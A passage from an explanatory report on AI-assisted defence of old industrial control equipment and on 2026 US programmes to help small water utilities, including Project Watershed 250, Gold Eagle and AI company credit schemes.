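For a small water utility, the cheapest improvement is usually to take its controllers off the internet, since this would have stopped most known attacks on such utilities. A refinery that has already done this gains more from its physical protections, because a patient intruder may eventually get through its network.

### AI for the defenders of old equipment

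The models that help attackers understand unfamiliar equipment can do the same for its owners. Insane Cyber had a model work on an investigation at a real industrial site, and it produced a first analysis in about ten minutes. Chief executive Dan Gunter, whose company sells software built around such models, estimated that the best human analyst would have needed about 120 hours. If an expert spends an hour checking the result, the work takes 70 minutes, about 100 times as fast by Gunter's estimate.

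In one mine, a model found systems that the operators didn't know they had, which is the first purpose of an inventory. In another case, it began to work out a manufacturer's undocumented protocol, got stuck, named the manual it needed and then wrote a program to read the traffic. Insane Cyber says this work normally takes weeks to months. Some of its customers have thousands of devices and a security team of two or three people, so they could not have done it themselves.

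Old and rare equipment may benefit most from AI-assisted defense. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint told Alspach that AI agents make it practical to develop protection for such equipment, which he thinks now takes little effort to attack.

The errors can be serious. Insane Cyber describes how a model may confidently mistake data from a mine's powerhouse for data from a public power substation, and base all its later advice on that. The company therefore makes the model label each conclusion as observed, inferred or assumed, and sends any warning of physical danger to a licensed engineer. A defender has to be more careful about such errors than a vandal, who may not mind if the advice breaks something.

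The AI companies' safeguards can also hinder defenders. Fable 5's classifiers should block a control-system assessment even if the utility itself asks for it, so the utility needs another model or special permission. Once the utility finds a flaw, somebody still has to test the update, wait for a shutdown and perhaps take a helicopter to the site, as some of Insane Cyber's customers must.

### Help for small utilities in 2026

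Small utilities often lack the staff to do any of this. Tisdale (2026) argued in written testimony to Congress in May that the threat falls hardest on small water systems and that federal programmes were failing rural ones. Several new programmes followed.

**The White House.** S&P Global reports that in July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to send defenders information about threats and fixes. On 31 August it launched Project Watershed 250, a cybersecurity pilot for water systems, with Texas as the first state, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. Kurrant's *Texas And White House Launch Free Cyber Defense Pilot* says that about a dozen companies will provide free security tools, test attacks and AI-assisted defence. Texas has more than 7,000 water systems, and the pilot is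 mainly for the small and rural ones. EPA and CISA are the federal partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026).

OpenAI's Daybreak for America offers the company's models to water systems, electricity providers and local governments, and includes a pilot to train state and local defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic committed up to $15 million in Claude credits, and smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop.

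Accenture, Dragos and SANS have launched a foundation to strengthen the defences of US utilities, one of several recent efforts that Sabin mentions.

Most of this is still a promise. The launch announcements describe what utilities can get, but not how many have received it or whether any exposed controllers have been taken off the internet. Reports also disagree on the length of the Texas pilot. Kurrant says six months, which would end in late February 2027. Cybersecurity Dive says 60 days, which would have ended in October, with a national expansion to follow. The clearest delivery so far is the first round of Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, but that programme selects its members and is unlikely to choose a rural water district.

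The sums are also small. If Anthropic's entire $15 million went to water utilities in grants of $100,000, it would reach 150 of the country's roughly 152,000 public water systems. Credits pay for model use, so they can't buy a replacement modem or pay someone to test a float switch on site.

Meanwhile the government had been cutting CISA, the agency that would normally coordinate such help. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that CISA had lost resources over the previous year. After the July attacks, the American Water Works Association asked Congress for the cybersecurity support it said utilities had long needed (AWWA, 7 August 2026).

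Congress already spends far more on building infrastructure than these programmes spend on defending it, and an overflow pipe or a smaller chemical container is cheapest to add during construction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity* examined the federal programmes that fund this construction. Apart from new Department of Energy programmes, it found only one without a cybersecurity focus that required anyone to consider cybersecurity.
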